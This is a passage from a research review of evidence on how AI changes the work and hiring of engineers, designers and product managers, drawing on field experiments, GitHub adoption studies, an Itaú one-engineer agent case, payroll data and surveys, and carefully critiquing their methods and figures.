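AI also changed the proposals that pairs wrote. Without AI, they tended to be either mostly technical or mostly commercial, probably because one partner dominated. With AI, more of them fell in between. The evidence for this is thin. It rests on a statistic that rises when scores form two clusters, and its value without AI was 0.564, only slightly above the value of about 0.555 that a completely even spread would give. With AI, it was 0.482.

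A more balanced proposal may still be unsound. For example, a commercial specialist might use AI to add a paragraph about a new razor coating without knowing whether a factory could apply it. The evaluators rated the proposals made with AI higher on novelty and business potential, but not significantly higher on feasibility.

Employees who rarely worked on new products did not measurably benefit from working with a partner when neither had AI. Working alone with AI, they gained about 0.32 standard deviations, roughly what a pair achieved when at least one partner regularly worked on new products. AI seems to have given them some of the help an experienced colleague would have provided.

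People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. They picked the best of their five about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI and 20% for picking at random. The paper suggests that this is because AI tends to agree with its users, and because people understand an idea less well when they did not develop it themselves. The ideas written with AI were better on the whole, so the chosen ones were still better on average. But the weaker selection matters for product managers, who spend much of their time choosing among ideas.

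AI users underrated their finished proposals, the opposite of the mistake METR's developers made. They were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect a place in the top tenth, although their proposals were better.

### What one day can't show

Most of the participants did not know each other, and none had to deal with the consequences of their proposals. Over several months of development, the R&D specialist might discover that the coating peels off, the commercial specialist might learn that shops won't stock the razor, and they would have to agree on a new plan. The trial ended before any of this could happen, and it did not track which proposals became products.

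It also can't show how people's skills change. A commercial specialist who works with R&D colleagues for years learns which of their objections are serious. If she works alone with AI instead, she may produce equally good proposals for a while and then become worse at spotting a bad one.

A company may not lose that contact, however. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a field experiment in which adopting AI led to more contact between colleagues. The paper attributes this to AI freeing up time for working together and making people who use it more useful to consult.

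The results are also specific to one company and to models that were more than two years old by late 2026. Four of the researchers work for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute. Random assignment and blind scoring limit how much these ties could have influenced the main result.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

Programmers can cross a similar boundary when they work in a programming language they don't know. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub from January 2024 to April 2026. Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author to the commits it makes, so the researchers used the first such commit to date when each developer adopted the tool. They identified the languages from the files each commit changed.

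Of these developers, 2,813 adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025. The other 2,533 adopted it in the following four months and served as the comparison group until they did. The researchers included only people who made at least five commits with Claude Code, so the results do not describe those who tried it once and gave up.

In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than expected. Beforehand they had averaged 0.9 languages a month, a figure lowered by the many months with no public work. In months when they did write code, the early adopters had used about 2.9. The gain fell to 1.2 languages a month after adoption and 0.7 the month after that, and it faded towards zero in the second half of the first year.

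Developers also started using 1.2 more new languages than expected in the month of adoption, where a new language is one that had not appeared in their public work since January 2024. Among developers who had been active in at least half of the months before adoption, the figure was about 0.7. This is probably the better estimate, because almost any language looks new for someone with little public work. It may still be too high, since a developer who had used Rust for years at work would count as new to it the first time she published Rust code.

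Quispe and Xu tested whether their method had produced the result. About two thirds of the increase in new languages remained when they ignored the languages in each developer's first Claude Code commit. About two thirds of the increase in total languages remained when they removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, though some of the remaining commits may have involved undisclosed AI use. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with each adoption date set a year earlier.

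### Why this is an association

None of these checks can show that Claude Code caused the change, because, as in the other GitHub studies, people chose when to adopt the tool. For example, a Python developer who decides to build a phone app may install Claude Code because the app requires Swift, which she doesn't know. Her decision to build the app would lead to both her first Claude Code commit and her first Swift file.

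Using later adopters as the comparison group doesn't solve this, because they also came to want the tool but weren't starting a new project that June. The test with false dates doesn't help either, because her project began at the real date. Developers' activity also rose in the month before adoption, as you would expect if a new project came first, though some people may have tried the tool before publishing anything made with it.

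For these reasons, Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations. They say a causal claim would need a reason for adoption unrelated to the developer's plans, such as a free version that reached some regions before others. A study could then compare developers who could get the tool early with similar ones who had to wait.

The researchers also distinguish between what a developer can produce and what she knows. They do not claim that she has learned Swift, only that she can now deliver something written in it. In their model, the advantage of delegating work in a language the developer doesn't know at all is

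B = λ·a·z − κ − r − (ρ/2)·σ²,

where λ is the share of the work that the agent does, a is the developer's general ability to describe, divide and check work, z is the agent's competence, κ is the cost of checking, r is the cost of running the agent, and the last term is a penalty for errors that get through, which depends on how unpredictable they are (σ²) and how much she dislikes risk (ρ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ = 0.8, a = 1 and z = 10, so the agent's work is worth 8. After subtracting 3 for checking, 1 for computing and 1 for the risk of errors, delegation is worth 3. If she needs twice as much effort to check the code because she can't read Swift, delegation is worth nothing. A more competent agent makes the work more valuable, but a developer with no ability to describe or check it (a = 0) gains nothing from any agent. The model assumes this, and the researchers did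 not measure it. Their data show only that people published code in new languages, not whether the code was good.

### One engineer and four agents at a bank

The Brazilian bank Itaú tried an extreme version of this in August and September 2025. The case study *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, May 2026) describes how one engineer built a digital-signature service for people without an account at the bank. The bank had planned the project for four engineers over 18 weeks. The service was new, but it had to work with the bank's older systems, some of them poorly documented, and comply with financial regulation.

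The engineer directed four agents:

- A product-management agent turned the business needs into short descriptions of what users should be able to do.
- A specification agent read all nine of the project's code repositories and drafted detailed instructions for the code.
- An interactive agent wrote the business rules and the parts that customers see, and the engineer reviewed each piece.
- An autonomous agent wrote more routine code, such as connections to other systems.

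The engineer delivered all five planned features in nine weeks, and accepted 90% of the AI-written code at first review without structural changes. Testers found one fault before release, and the paper reports none afterwards.

Some of the quality measures are weaker evidence than they seem. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank's system released a feature only after its tests passed. The agents also wrote the tests from the same specifications as the code, so the tests could have missed a misunderstanding in a specification.

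The measure of productivity is even less clear. The bank uses an AI to assign complexity points to each piece of work. According to the paper, the effort per point fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2 hours, a reduction of 51%, but those numbers give 75%. The 2.2 also appears to be in the wrong unit. The project earned 890 points, which at 2.2 hours each would have taken 1,958 hours, or about 218 hours a week. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.2 points per hour, which works out to a more plausible 45 hours a week. But the reduction would then be about 95%, which is hard to believe unless the AI gave this project more points than it gave earlier ones for similar work.

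Counting people and weeks is safer. The plan required 72 engineer-weeks (4 × 18) and the project took 9, a cut of 87.5%. The reported cut in staff costs is almost the same, 88%, from 492,000 to 60,000 reais, so the cost saving is only as reliable as the original plan. The paper also reports that the old team normally delivered four or five features in 12 weeks. At that pace, five features would have taken 12 to 15 weeks, so the one engineer finished 25% to 40% sooner, not 50% sooner as a comparison with the 18-week plan suggests. The project still used at least 80% less engineering time than the team would have needed at its usual pace.

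### How far one case goes

Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the speed to fewer handovers. In an ordinary team, a question about security or design may wait days for a meeting, while the engineer could get an answer from an agent within minutes. The average piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to go through the process, because it had to wait for approvals. One person built each feature, but an accessibility specialist signed it off and a human reviewer tested it before release.

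The project also suited the method. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, and the bank already had established technical standards. The agents' code broke where an old system had undocumented behavior, and fixing it took more work than writing a fuller specification would have. A newcomer would probably have missed more of these problems.

One of the researchers was also the engineer, so the person judging the experiment had an interest in its success. There was also no comparison team working at the same time. The researchers defined their measures in advance, and the bank's own systems recorded most of the numbers. The researchers call the project a boundary test and don't recommend one-person teams in general, partly because the work would stall if that person left. The case shows that such a project is possible under good conditions, but not how often it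 would succeed, and it doesn't cover the years of maintenance afterward.

### Producing a first version and judging it

Another field experiment suggests that AI helps less as people move further from their own work. At IG, a British financial technology company, researchers asked three groups to plan and then write an article for the company's website. According to Fortune (2026), the groups were web analysts, who regularly write such articles; marketing specialists, who do related work; and data scientists and software developers, whose work is more distant. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, found that AI closed more of the gap with the web analysts for the marketing specialists than for the data scientists and developers. It also helped more with planning than with writing.

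This fits the results from Procter & Gamble, where AI improved people's ideas but not the feasibility of their proposals. It fits the Itaú case less well, because agents did most of the execution there, but the engineer was an expert in most of what they produced. The one fault that testers found was in accessibility, one of the few areas where the engineer had less depth. That is where one would expect a fault, though a single fault is weak evidence.

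People can judge some parts of a first version without being specialists. A product manager who builds a prototype of the checkout page can see whether it asks for the right information and whether the wording is clear. She probably can't see that the page calculates the discount in the customer's browser, where a dishonest customer could change it. An engineer would ask about that straight away. Similarly, an engineer who uses AI to write customer interview questions may not notice that "Would a faster checkout be useful?" encourages people to say yes.

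These problems do not show up when someone tries the first version. The students who built a game with an agent had training in programming and ended up with a working program, but they understood it less well than those who wrote their own. Someone working outside her speciality has less knowledge to judge by, so a good-looking result is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

A team can still save a lot of time if the second specialist checks the work instead of producing it. Suppose an engineer would need ten hours to build the discount field, and a designer builds it with an agent in four. If the engineer then checks and corrects it in three hours, the team has spent seven hours instead of ten. If the code is so tangled that the check takes eight hours, the team has spent twelve, and the engineer has saved only two hours of her own.

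Vilas Boas and colleagues propose a similar compromise, which they have not tested. Two engineers would direct the agents and check each other's decisions, while a product specialist would work with several such pairs, helping mostly with the early specifications.

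## Hiring and employment of software developers and designers

If one person with AI can do work that used to take two, a company may need fewer people. So far the change has appeared mainly in hiring. American companies employ fewer young people in jobs that AI can partly do, including software development, while total employment in those jobs has kept growing. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, and there is almost no evidence about designers.

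### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses data from ADP, which runs payroll for American companies with more than 26 million workers. The study was first released in August 2025, and the August 2026 version follows the same companies month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. Its sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

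Payroll records show a person's age and job title but not whether they use AI, so the researchers used ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks. They sorted occupations into five groups by this exposure, and software development is in the most exposed group.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, there would be 110 young workers in them today for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89, so the shortfall is

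1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap came from differences in hiring, not from companies dismissing young people. Departures fell in both kinds of job, and at least as much in the most exposed ones. The age band helps explain why the gap grew so fast. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 was over 25 by June 2026, so the size of the group now depends almost entirely on how many young people companies have hired since.

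The fall was also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Only handing tasks over was associated with lower employment of young workers, and the association weakened steadily with age. The researchers call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, such as how to check a card's expiry date, more easily than what people learn on the job, such as which part of an old payment system fails on busy days.

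Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs. But the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates make companies hire less. To test whether rates explained the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly employment in each occupation usually reacts to them, and the gap hardly changed. This adjustment may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work, because their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Their stronger evidence is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

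Companies also hired heavily for exposed jobs during the pandemic, so the later fall could be a correction. The researchers argue that the fall was too large for that. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A correction should have ended there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points.

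The tax explanation rests on a change that took effect in 2022, after which American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. That made engineers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap looks much the same when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology companies.

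This reply supports the study's general claim, because tax rules for software cannot be the only cause if young people in other exposed jobs also lost ground. But over-hiring and the tax change could still explain a good part of what happened to young developers, in addition to any effect of AI. The study is therefore better evidence about young office workers in general than about developers.

### How much the estimate depends on method

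The table shows how each adjustment changes the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. Asterisks mark estimates less than two standard errors from zero, which could easily be due to chance.

| Adjusted for | Companies tracked since 2018 | Companies tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
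| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1* | −5.9* |
| All three | −8.0* | −5.1* |

Adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more. If graduates were faring worse for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the lower, adjusted estimates are right. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two sets of estimates as the ends of a range.

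Earlier versions of the study emphasized a comparison between young workers in exposed jobs and young workers in less exposed jobs at the same company in the same month, which cancelled out anything that hit the whole company, such as losing a big customer. This showed a relative fall of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. The estimates within companies still point to a decline, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did. The new headline figure of 19% is easier to understand, but it does not remove the effects of shocks to particular companies.

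The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points there and 13 points in the ADP payroll data. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap is similar in the two sources, at 21 and 23 points. But ADP's sample leans towards large employers, and some young people may have found jobs at smaller companies instead.

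Other studies from 2026 are just as divided. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found that industries exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, but some of the decline may have begun earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a link with AI when they applied the same method to payroll data. Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, TechInformed reports.

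### Companies that were offered Copilot early

All of those studies infer AI's effect from the kind of job. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) instead compares companies that got an AI tool earlier with companies that got it later, when the reason for the difference in timing was unrelated to their hiring plans. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

The sample is 5,425 companies, mostly large, that already used GitHub's paid platform for big organisations. Each contract had a review date set before GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in early 2023. GitHub's sales staff could offer Copilot at the review, so a company with a review in February heard about it sooner than one with a review in November, purely because of the scheduled date.

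Twelve months after a review, the share of companies with Copilot was 19.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, and hiring of technical staff was 0.087 lower on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. Assuming that the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the same calculation as in Microsoft's own Copilot trial gives the effect on companies that took up the tool because of the review:

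−0.087 / 0.193 ≈ −0.45, and e^(−0.45) ≈ 0.64.

These companies hired about 36% fewer technical staff than they would have without Copilot, though the interval is very wide, from 3% to 65%. Software engineering accounted for the decline, while hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding, did not detectably change. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%, with an interval from 1% to 85%. As a check, the researchers looked at accountants and financial analysts, whose work AI may affect but Copilot does not, and found no change in hiring.

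An ordinary comparison would have suggested the opposite. Companies that adopted Copilot employed 1.8% more software engineers afterwards, but their engineering teams had already been growing. Growing companies have more money for new tools, so the same problem may affect a July 2026 report that employment at heavy users of AI rose by about 10% in their first two years of using it (Hale, 2026, *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*).

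Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures or in the total number of technical staff. This agrees with Chen and Stratton, who found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted coding tools. Stable headcount is also consistent with a large fall in hiring, because headcount changes slowly. Companies in the sample hired the equivalent of about 2.5% of their staff each month and lost 1.8%. If these rates hold for technical staff, a 36% cut in hiring turns growth of 0.7% a month into a decline of 0.2%, so the team stays almost the same size over a year.

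By the twelfth month, there were probably few companies left to compare with, because most of these contracts come up for review about once a year. The data end in June 2025, so they mainly measure code completion and chat. Raymond and Dillon note that the people who were not hired may have found work at other companies, so the result does not show that fewer developers had jobs.

### How many developers and designers there are

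The United States had 1,687,890 software developers, 92,230 computer programmers and 70,190 web developers in 2025, according to official figures that Raymond and Dillon reproduce. It also had 113,330 web and digital interface designers, the category closest to product design, or about one for every fifteen software developers.

These counts cover a single year and are not broken down by experience, so they do not show whether junior jobs are disappearing. For developers, the payroll study comes closest to showing this because it groups workers by age. No comparable evidence exists for designers. Raymond and Dillon include interface designers in their definition of the technical labour market but give no separate estimate for them. The government's monthly household survey is already noisy for small groups defined by both age and occupation, and designers are a small occupation. Applying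 the findings about young developers to young designers is therefore a guess, and they may not hold, because AI changed the work of trained designers in the design experiments less than it changed coding.

### What Anthropic's customers said

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), the economists Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

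Most of the reductions came from companies not making new hires, because they expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company had an agent check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the company's data themselves. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many companies also cut back on contractors, especially those abroad. Those cuts would not appear in American payroll data.

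The interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs. Some companies let one person run a whole process from start to finish. Others moved staff to work that had become a bottleneck, such as code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. For example, an online shop might stop hiring testers and ask its existing testers to review AI agents' changes to the checkout page.

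The 58 companies were all American business customers of Anthropic, and the researchers chose them for variety, from startups and law firms to manufacturers and trucking companies. They can show which kinds of change occur and how managers explain them, but not how common those changes are in the economy, since companies that never adopted AI, or gave up on it, are missing. Managers who had just dismissed half a department may have been less willing to talk. And a manager who tells an AI supplier that AI reduced hiring may be leaving out weak sales as a cause.

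Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical expertise, according to the company's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese-language summary, Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), reports that junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of the technical workforce.

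Anthropic may have employed more juniors even as their share of technical staff fell, because the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled, then for every 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, there were later 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third. Outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, according to a Guardian article cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The Guardian noted that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market.

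### What executives report

AI's effect on jobs looks much smaller among companies in general. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Nearly 90% of the companies had seen no effect on employment or productivity so far, according to *The Human Side of the AI Stack*, a page by the investment firm Georgian.

The executives' answers are compatible with two thirds of Anthropic's customers hiring less. Those customers had paid for one of the strongest AI systems and agreed to talk about it, while the executives worked at many kinds of companies, most of which probably employ few developers. The survey was also published in February 2026, before most of that year's growth in agents. An executive may also answer "no effect" when total headcount has not changed, even if the company now hires three graduates a year instead of six.

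Companies' forecasts of job cuts from AI have been unreliable. In McKinsey's survey a year ago, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In this year's survey, 14% said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change (Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). The two surveys may have had different respondents, but the gap is a good reason to discount announcements about future cuts.

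### Did AI cause Canva's layoffs?

In November 2026 the Australian design-software company Canva announced that it would eliminate or relocate more than 1,200 jobs, almost a quarter of its staff. Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* presents Canva as harmed by the AI it helped to spread. If that were right, the case would be important, because Canva both makes AI design tools and employs designers.

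Canva said it wanted to "collapse layers" of its organisation and bring more teams together in person. Its chief executive, Melanie Perkins, told staff that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade. The reasons quoted in the article do not mention AI. Some of the 1,200 jobs are moving elsewhere rather than disappearing, but the total does not show how many.

AI may still have played a part. Canva may now need fewer employees to do the same work, or its customers may be asking a chatbot for a poster instead of opening Canva. The article argues for the second explanation, which would explain slower growth. If so, the jobs disappeared because a competitor's product improved, which is little evidence of whether AI can do the work of Canva's own designers and engineers.

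Canva would have to publish which jobs it cut, whether AI now does that work, and whether the remaining teams produce as much as before to show that AI had replaced staff. Without those facts, the layoffs should not count as evidence that AI does designers' jobs. Companies' claims to investors about efficiency need the same evidence. Neely reports that ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". ServiceNow sells automation software, so the statement is partly an advertisement, and a company whose sales were slowing might also explain reduced hiring this way.

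### How junior hiring can fall while employment holds steady

A hypothetical company has 100 engineers, 20 of them juniors. In a normal year 12 people leave, 5 juniors become experienced engineers, and the company hires 7 juniors and 5 experienced people to stay the same size. Then it decides that agents can do most of what new juniors used to do, so it hires only 2 juniors and fills the other 10 places with experienced people who can direct and check the agents.

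| | Juniors | Experienced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Leave the company | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Become experienced | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Hired | +2 | +10 | +12 |
| End of the year | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The company still has 100 engineers. It has dismissed nobody, and no more people left than usual, but it hired 71% fewer juniors, which graduates looking for a first job notice at once. If it keeps hiring at this rate, and each year a tenth of the juniors leave and a quarter become experienced, it will have about 7 juniors after five years. The change is similarly hard to see in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a 19% gap in their jobs exposed to AI amounts to about 1% of all employment.

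One company can hire fewer juniors for years by recruiting experienced engineers from its competitors, but the whole industry can't, because each of those hires leaves a vacancy at another company. Suppose an industry has 80,000 experienced engineers. Each year 4,000 of them retire or change career, and 4,000 juniors who started five years earlier replace them. Then, in 2026, companies halve their junior hiring to 2,000 a year.

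For five years, the number of experienced engineers stays the same, because the juniors hired before 2026 are still gaining experience. From 2031, 4,000 experienced engineers leave each year and only 2,000 replace them, so by the end of 2035 the industry has 70,000 instead of 80,000. Companies could start hiring juniors again when they noticed the shortage, but the new hires would need another five years to become experienced. Neely makes the same argument, and adds that juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending the work themselves. The students who understood their game less well after letting an agent write it provide a little evidence for that.

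Higher pay for experienced engineers would eventually make training juniors more attractive. But a company that trains juniors may lose them to competitors, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others. A shortage of experienced engineers would matter less if AI could do more of their work by then, or if juniors learned faster with it. Companies that stop hiring juniors now are in effect betting on one of these outcomes, and they won't know whether they were right until the early 2030s.

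## What product managers already do with AI, and which changes may follow

Product managers use AI mainly to write and summarise, and most report that it saves time. It is much less clear whether it improves their products. Apart from Figma's trial, the main experiment on their work is a small one that McKinsey published in 2024, so predictions about the job have to rely heavily on what happened to engineers and designers.

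### What product managers at Microsoft hand over

In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied product managers at Microsoft. They emailed a survey to 5,111 people in one division between April and June 2025, and 885 answered. Of these, 731 also let the researchers see their job title, their country and how often they used Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers also interviewed 15 people.

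Among respondents who did not manage other people, 62% used AI daily or almost daily. The table shows what they used it for.

| Task | Share who used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or refining documents | 73% |
| Summarising documents | 52% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 35% |
| Writing emails and other communications | 33% |
| User research or data analysis | 22% |
| Prototyping and writing code | 12% |

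The last figure is probably out of date, because interactive agents had only begun to spread at the time. One respondent had already turned a research paper into a working prototype in less than two hours, and estimated that doing this by hand would have taken one or two days.

Most respondents said AI often saved them time (81%) and improved the quality of their work (72%). But 56% said their work took as much effort as before. Some of them may spend the saved time checking the output, since 47% said inaccurate or poor output limited their use of AI. Others may do more work in the same hours.

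In the usage logs, people who said they used AI more often sent Copilot more requests, but the correlation was only 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. The logs covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot, so someone who used another tool instead would look inactive.

Microsoft sells Copilot and encourages its staff to use it, and the researchers were all affiliated with Microsoft. Only 17% of the people they emailed answered, probably those with more interest in AI. Product managers at a company with stricter rules or worse tools may use AI much less.

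### What they keep for themselves

Product managers readily handed over meeting notes and formatting to AI. They were more reluctant to hand over strategy and specifications, which describe what a product must do. Ulloa and colleagues found that the main reasons concerned identity, accountability and what colleagues would think.

Some product managers kept a task for themselves, rather than using AI, because it was part of who they were. A former journalist refused to let AI dilute their personal writing style, and another respondent called written communication a craft. Others kept work because they would have to answer for its mistakes. One respondent had handed a newsletter over to AI but still felt accountable for it because it went out under their name. Another said that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

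Colleagues also affected how people used AI. Some people used it less because teammates disliked it, and one still had to send handwritten-style meeting notes because senior leaders expected them. Another described extra work fixing text that colleagues had generated with AI and not revised. However, one in four managers reported pressure from leadership to use AI more.

Missing context was a more practical obstacle. About a fifth of respondents saw no relevant use for AI in their work, and one wanted examples that fit their own job rather than product management in general.

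These reasons don't show which tasks AI does badly. The former journalist might write no better than a current model, and an employer in a hurry may not care that writing is the journalist's craft. Accountability will probably keep a task in human hands for longer, because when a checkout page loses money, the company still wants a person who can explain why. But accountability applies more to the final decision than to the drafting, so nearly three quarters of respondents could use AI on documents while many insisted on staying responsible for them.

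### McKinsey's trial with 40 product managers

The consulting firm McKinsey says AI makes product managers 40% more productive, based on a trial described in its *How generative AI could accelerate software product time to market*. Participants worked individually on tasks from three phases of product development, such as summarising user research, writing a requirements document and listing the work for engineers. In three groups, they rotated through the phases with different access to AI, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT and specialised tools.

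McKinsey's *AI fast-tracks software tasks*, which dates the original article to May 31, 2024, gives the times for the 40 participants. Tasks heavy in reading and writing took 116 minutes without AI and 70 with it, while tasks with less of either, such as gathering data, took 69 and 59. The total fell from 185 minutes to 129, or by 30%. That makes participants about 1.4 times as fast with AI, so the headline figure is a gain in speed on a few hours of chosen tasks.

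McKinsey also reports that products reached the market 5% sooner over a six-month cycle, or about nine days. This seems to be a projection, since it assumes that everyone else involved changes how they work to keep up. It also implies that the tasks in the trial make up only about a sixth of the cycle:

0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17.

By that estimate, an AI that did all these tasks instantly would bring the release forward by about a month, because the rest of the cycle is other people's work and waiting time.

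When using AI, experienced product managers kept the quality of their documents high, while junior ones got faster but produced worse work. McKinsey suggests this is because experienced people are better at reviewing the AI's output. Junior developers seemed to gain most in the early Copilot trials, but those trials mostly counted finished work, so a similar loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

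The study had 40 people in three groups, so differences by experience rest on very few participants, and the article gives no margins of error. McKinsey also advises companies on adopting AI. The study found that every participant enjoyed the tasks more with AI, which the article's summary generously describes as a 100 percent improvement in employee experience.

### Newer surveys

By 2026 more product managers used AI, but the new evidence comes mostly from surveys. Product Focus (2026), a company that trains product managers, surveyed 677 of them in 40 countries. It found that 69% used AI frequently, up from 49% a year earlier. While 97% said AI had improved their personal productivity, 64% said it had improved their product outcomes, such as decisions or business results.

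The Product Focus survey counts people, not the size of their gains, so it can't support the company's conclusion that a third of the productivity gain is lost before it reaches the business. Everyone could have saved ten minutes a week while two thirds of them worked on products that were improving anyway. Outcomes also take longer to appear than time savings. The direction of the gap is consistent with the GitHub and company studies, but its size doesn't measure how much of the gain is lost.

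The survey also identified five organisational conditions associated with better results. Where all five were present, 44% of people said AI was significantly improving their product outcomes, compared with 9% in the comparison group. Only 8% of respondents, or about 54 people, had all five. People at well-run companies may rate everything more highly, including AI.

Product managers still mostly use AI for one task at a time. Britto (2026), in *AI-Native Product Management*, a paper from the telecoms company Ericsson, notes that a person normally has to ask for each summary or draft. He proposes that AI should continuously keep track of customers, competitors and earlier decisions, and alert the team when something changes. The proposal is a vision, and Britto says its effects still need testing.

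### Four tests for a task

The experience of engineers and designers suggests four things to ask about any task in product management before expecting AI to change it.

How much AI helps may depend partly on how quickly someone can check its output. Copilot's largest measured gain came from a trial in which twelve automatic tests showed programmers whether their web server worked. A product brief has no such test, and the team may not learn for months that the brief described the wrong problem.

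How useful AI is to product managers may depend on how much of the necessary context is written down. The experienced developers in METR's study knew things about their projects that no file contained, which probably made AI less useful to them. Similarly, a product manager may know that the finance director agreed to the new checkout page only on condition that refunds would fall. An AI that drafts the plan will leave that out unless someone wrote it down.

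On GitHub, gains from AI shrank at each stage before a release, so less of the gain should reach the finished product when a task has many stages still to go. Decisions are an exception, because cancelling a weak feature saves all the work that would have followed, however early the decision comes.

In companies that adopted agents, review became the bottleneck, so time that one person saved became time that another had to spend. The same can happen with documents. If AI saves a product manager an hour on a brief but makes it longer, and six colleagues each need ten more minutes to read it, the team saves no time overall.

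The table applies the tests to seven tasks. The last column contains inferences from the evidence on engineers and designers and from the few studies of product managers.

| Task | Time to check | Context in writing | Nearness to the product | Who reviews it | Expected change (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting requirements | Minutes for wording, months for whether it is the right feature | Partly | Far | Designers and engineers | Much faster drafts, little effect on releases |
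| Summarising customer feedback | Minutes per claim, much longer for omissions | Mostly | Far | The product manager | Large time savings |
| Querying data | Minutes, if the company has agreed definitions | Mostly | Near, when measuring a release | The product manager, or an analyst for big decisions | Large time savings and less waiting |
| Prototyping | Minutes for the look, hours for hidden faults | Partly | Middle | Customers and a designer, plus an engineer before release | Many more early versions |
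| Setting priorities | Months | Partly | Affects everything built | The team and its leaders | Better preparation, a human decision |
| Settling disagreements | Days to months | Rarely | Indirect | The people who disagree | Small |
| Answering for results | Months after release | Partly | After release | The company's leaders | Little, perhaps more to answer for |

### Reasons for the verdicts

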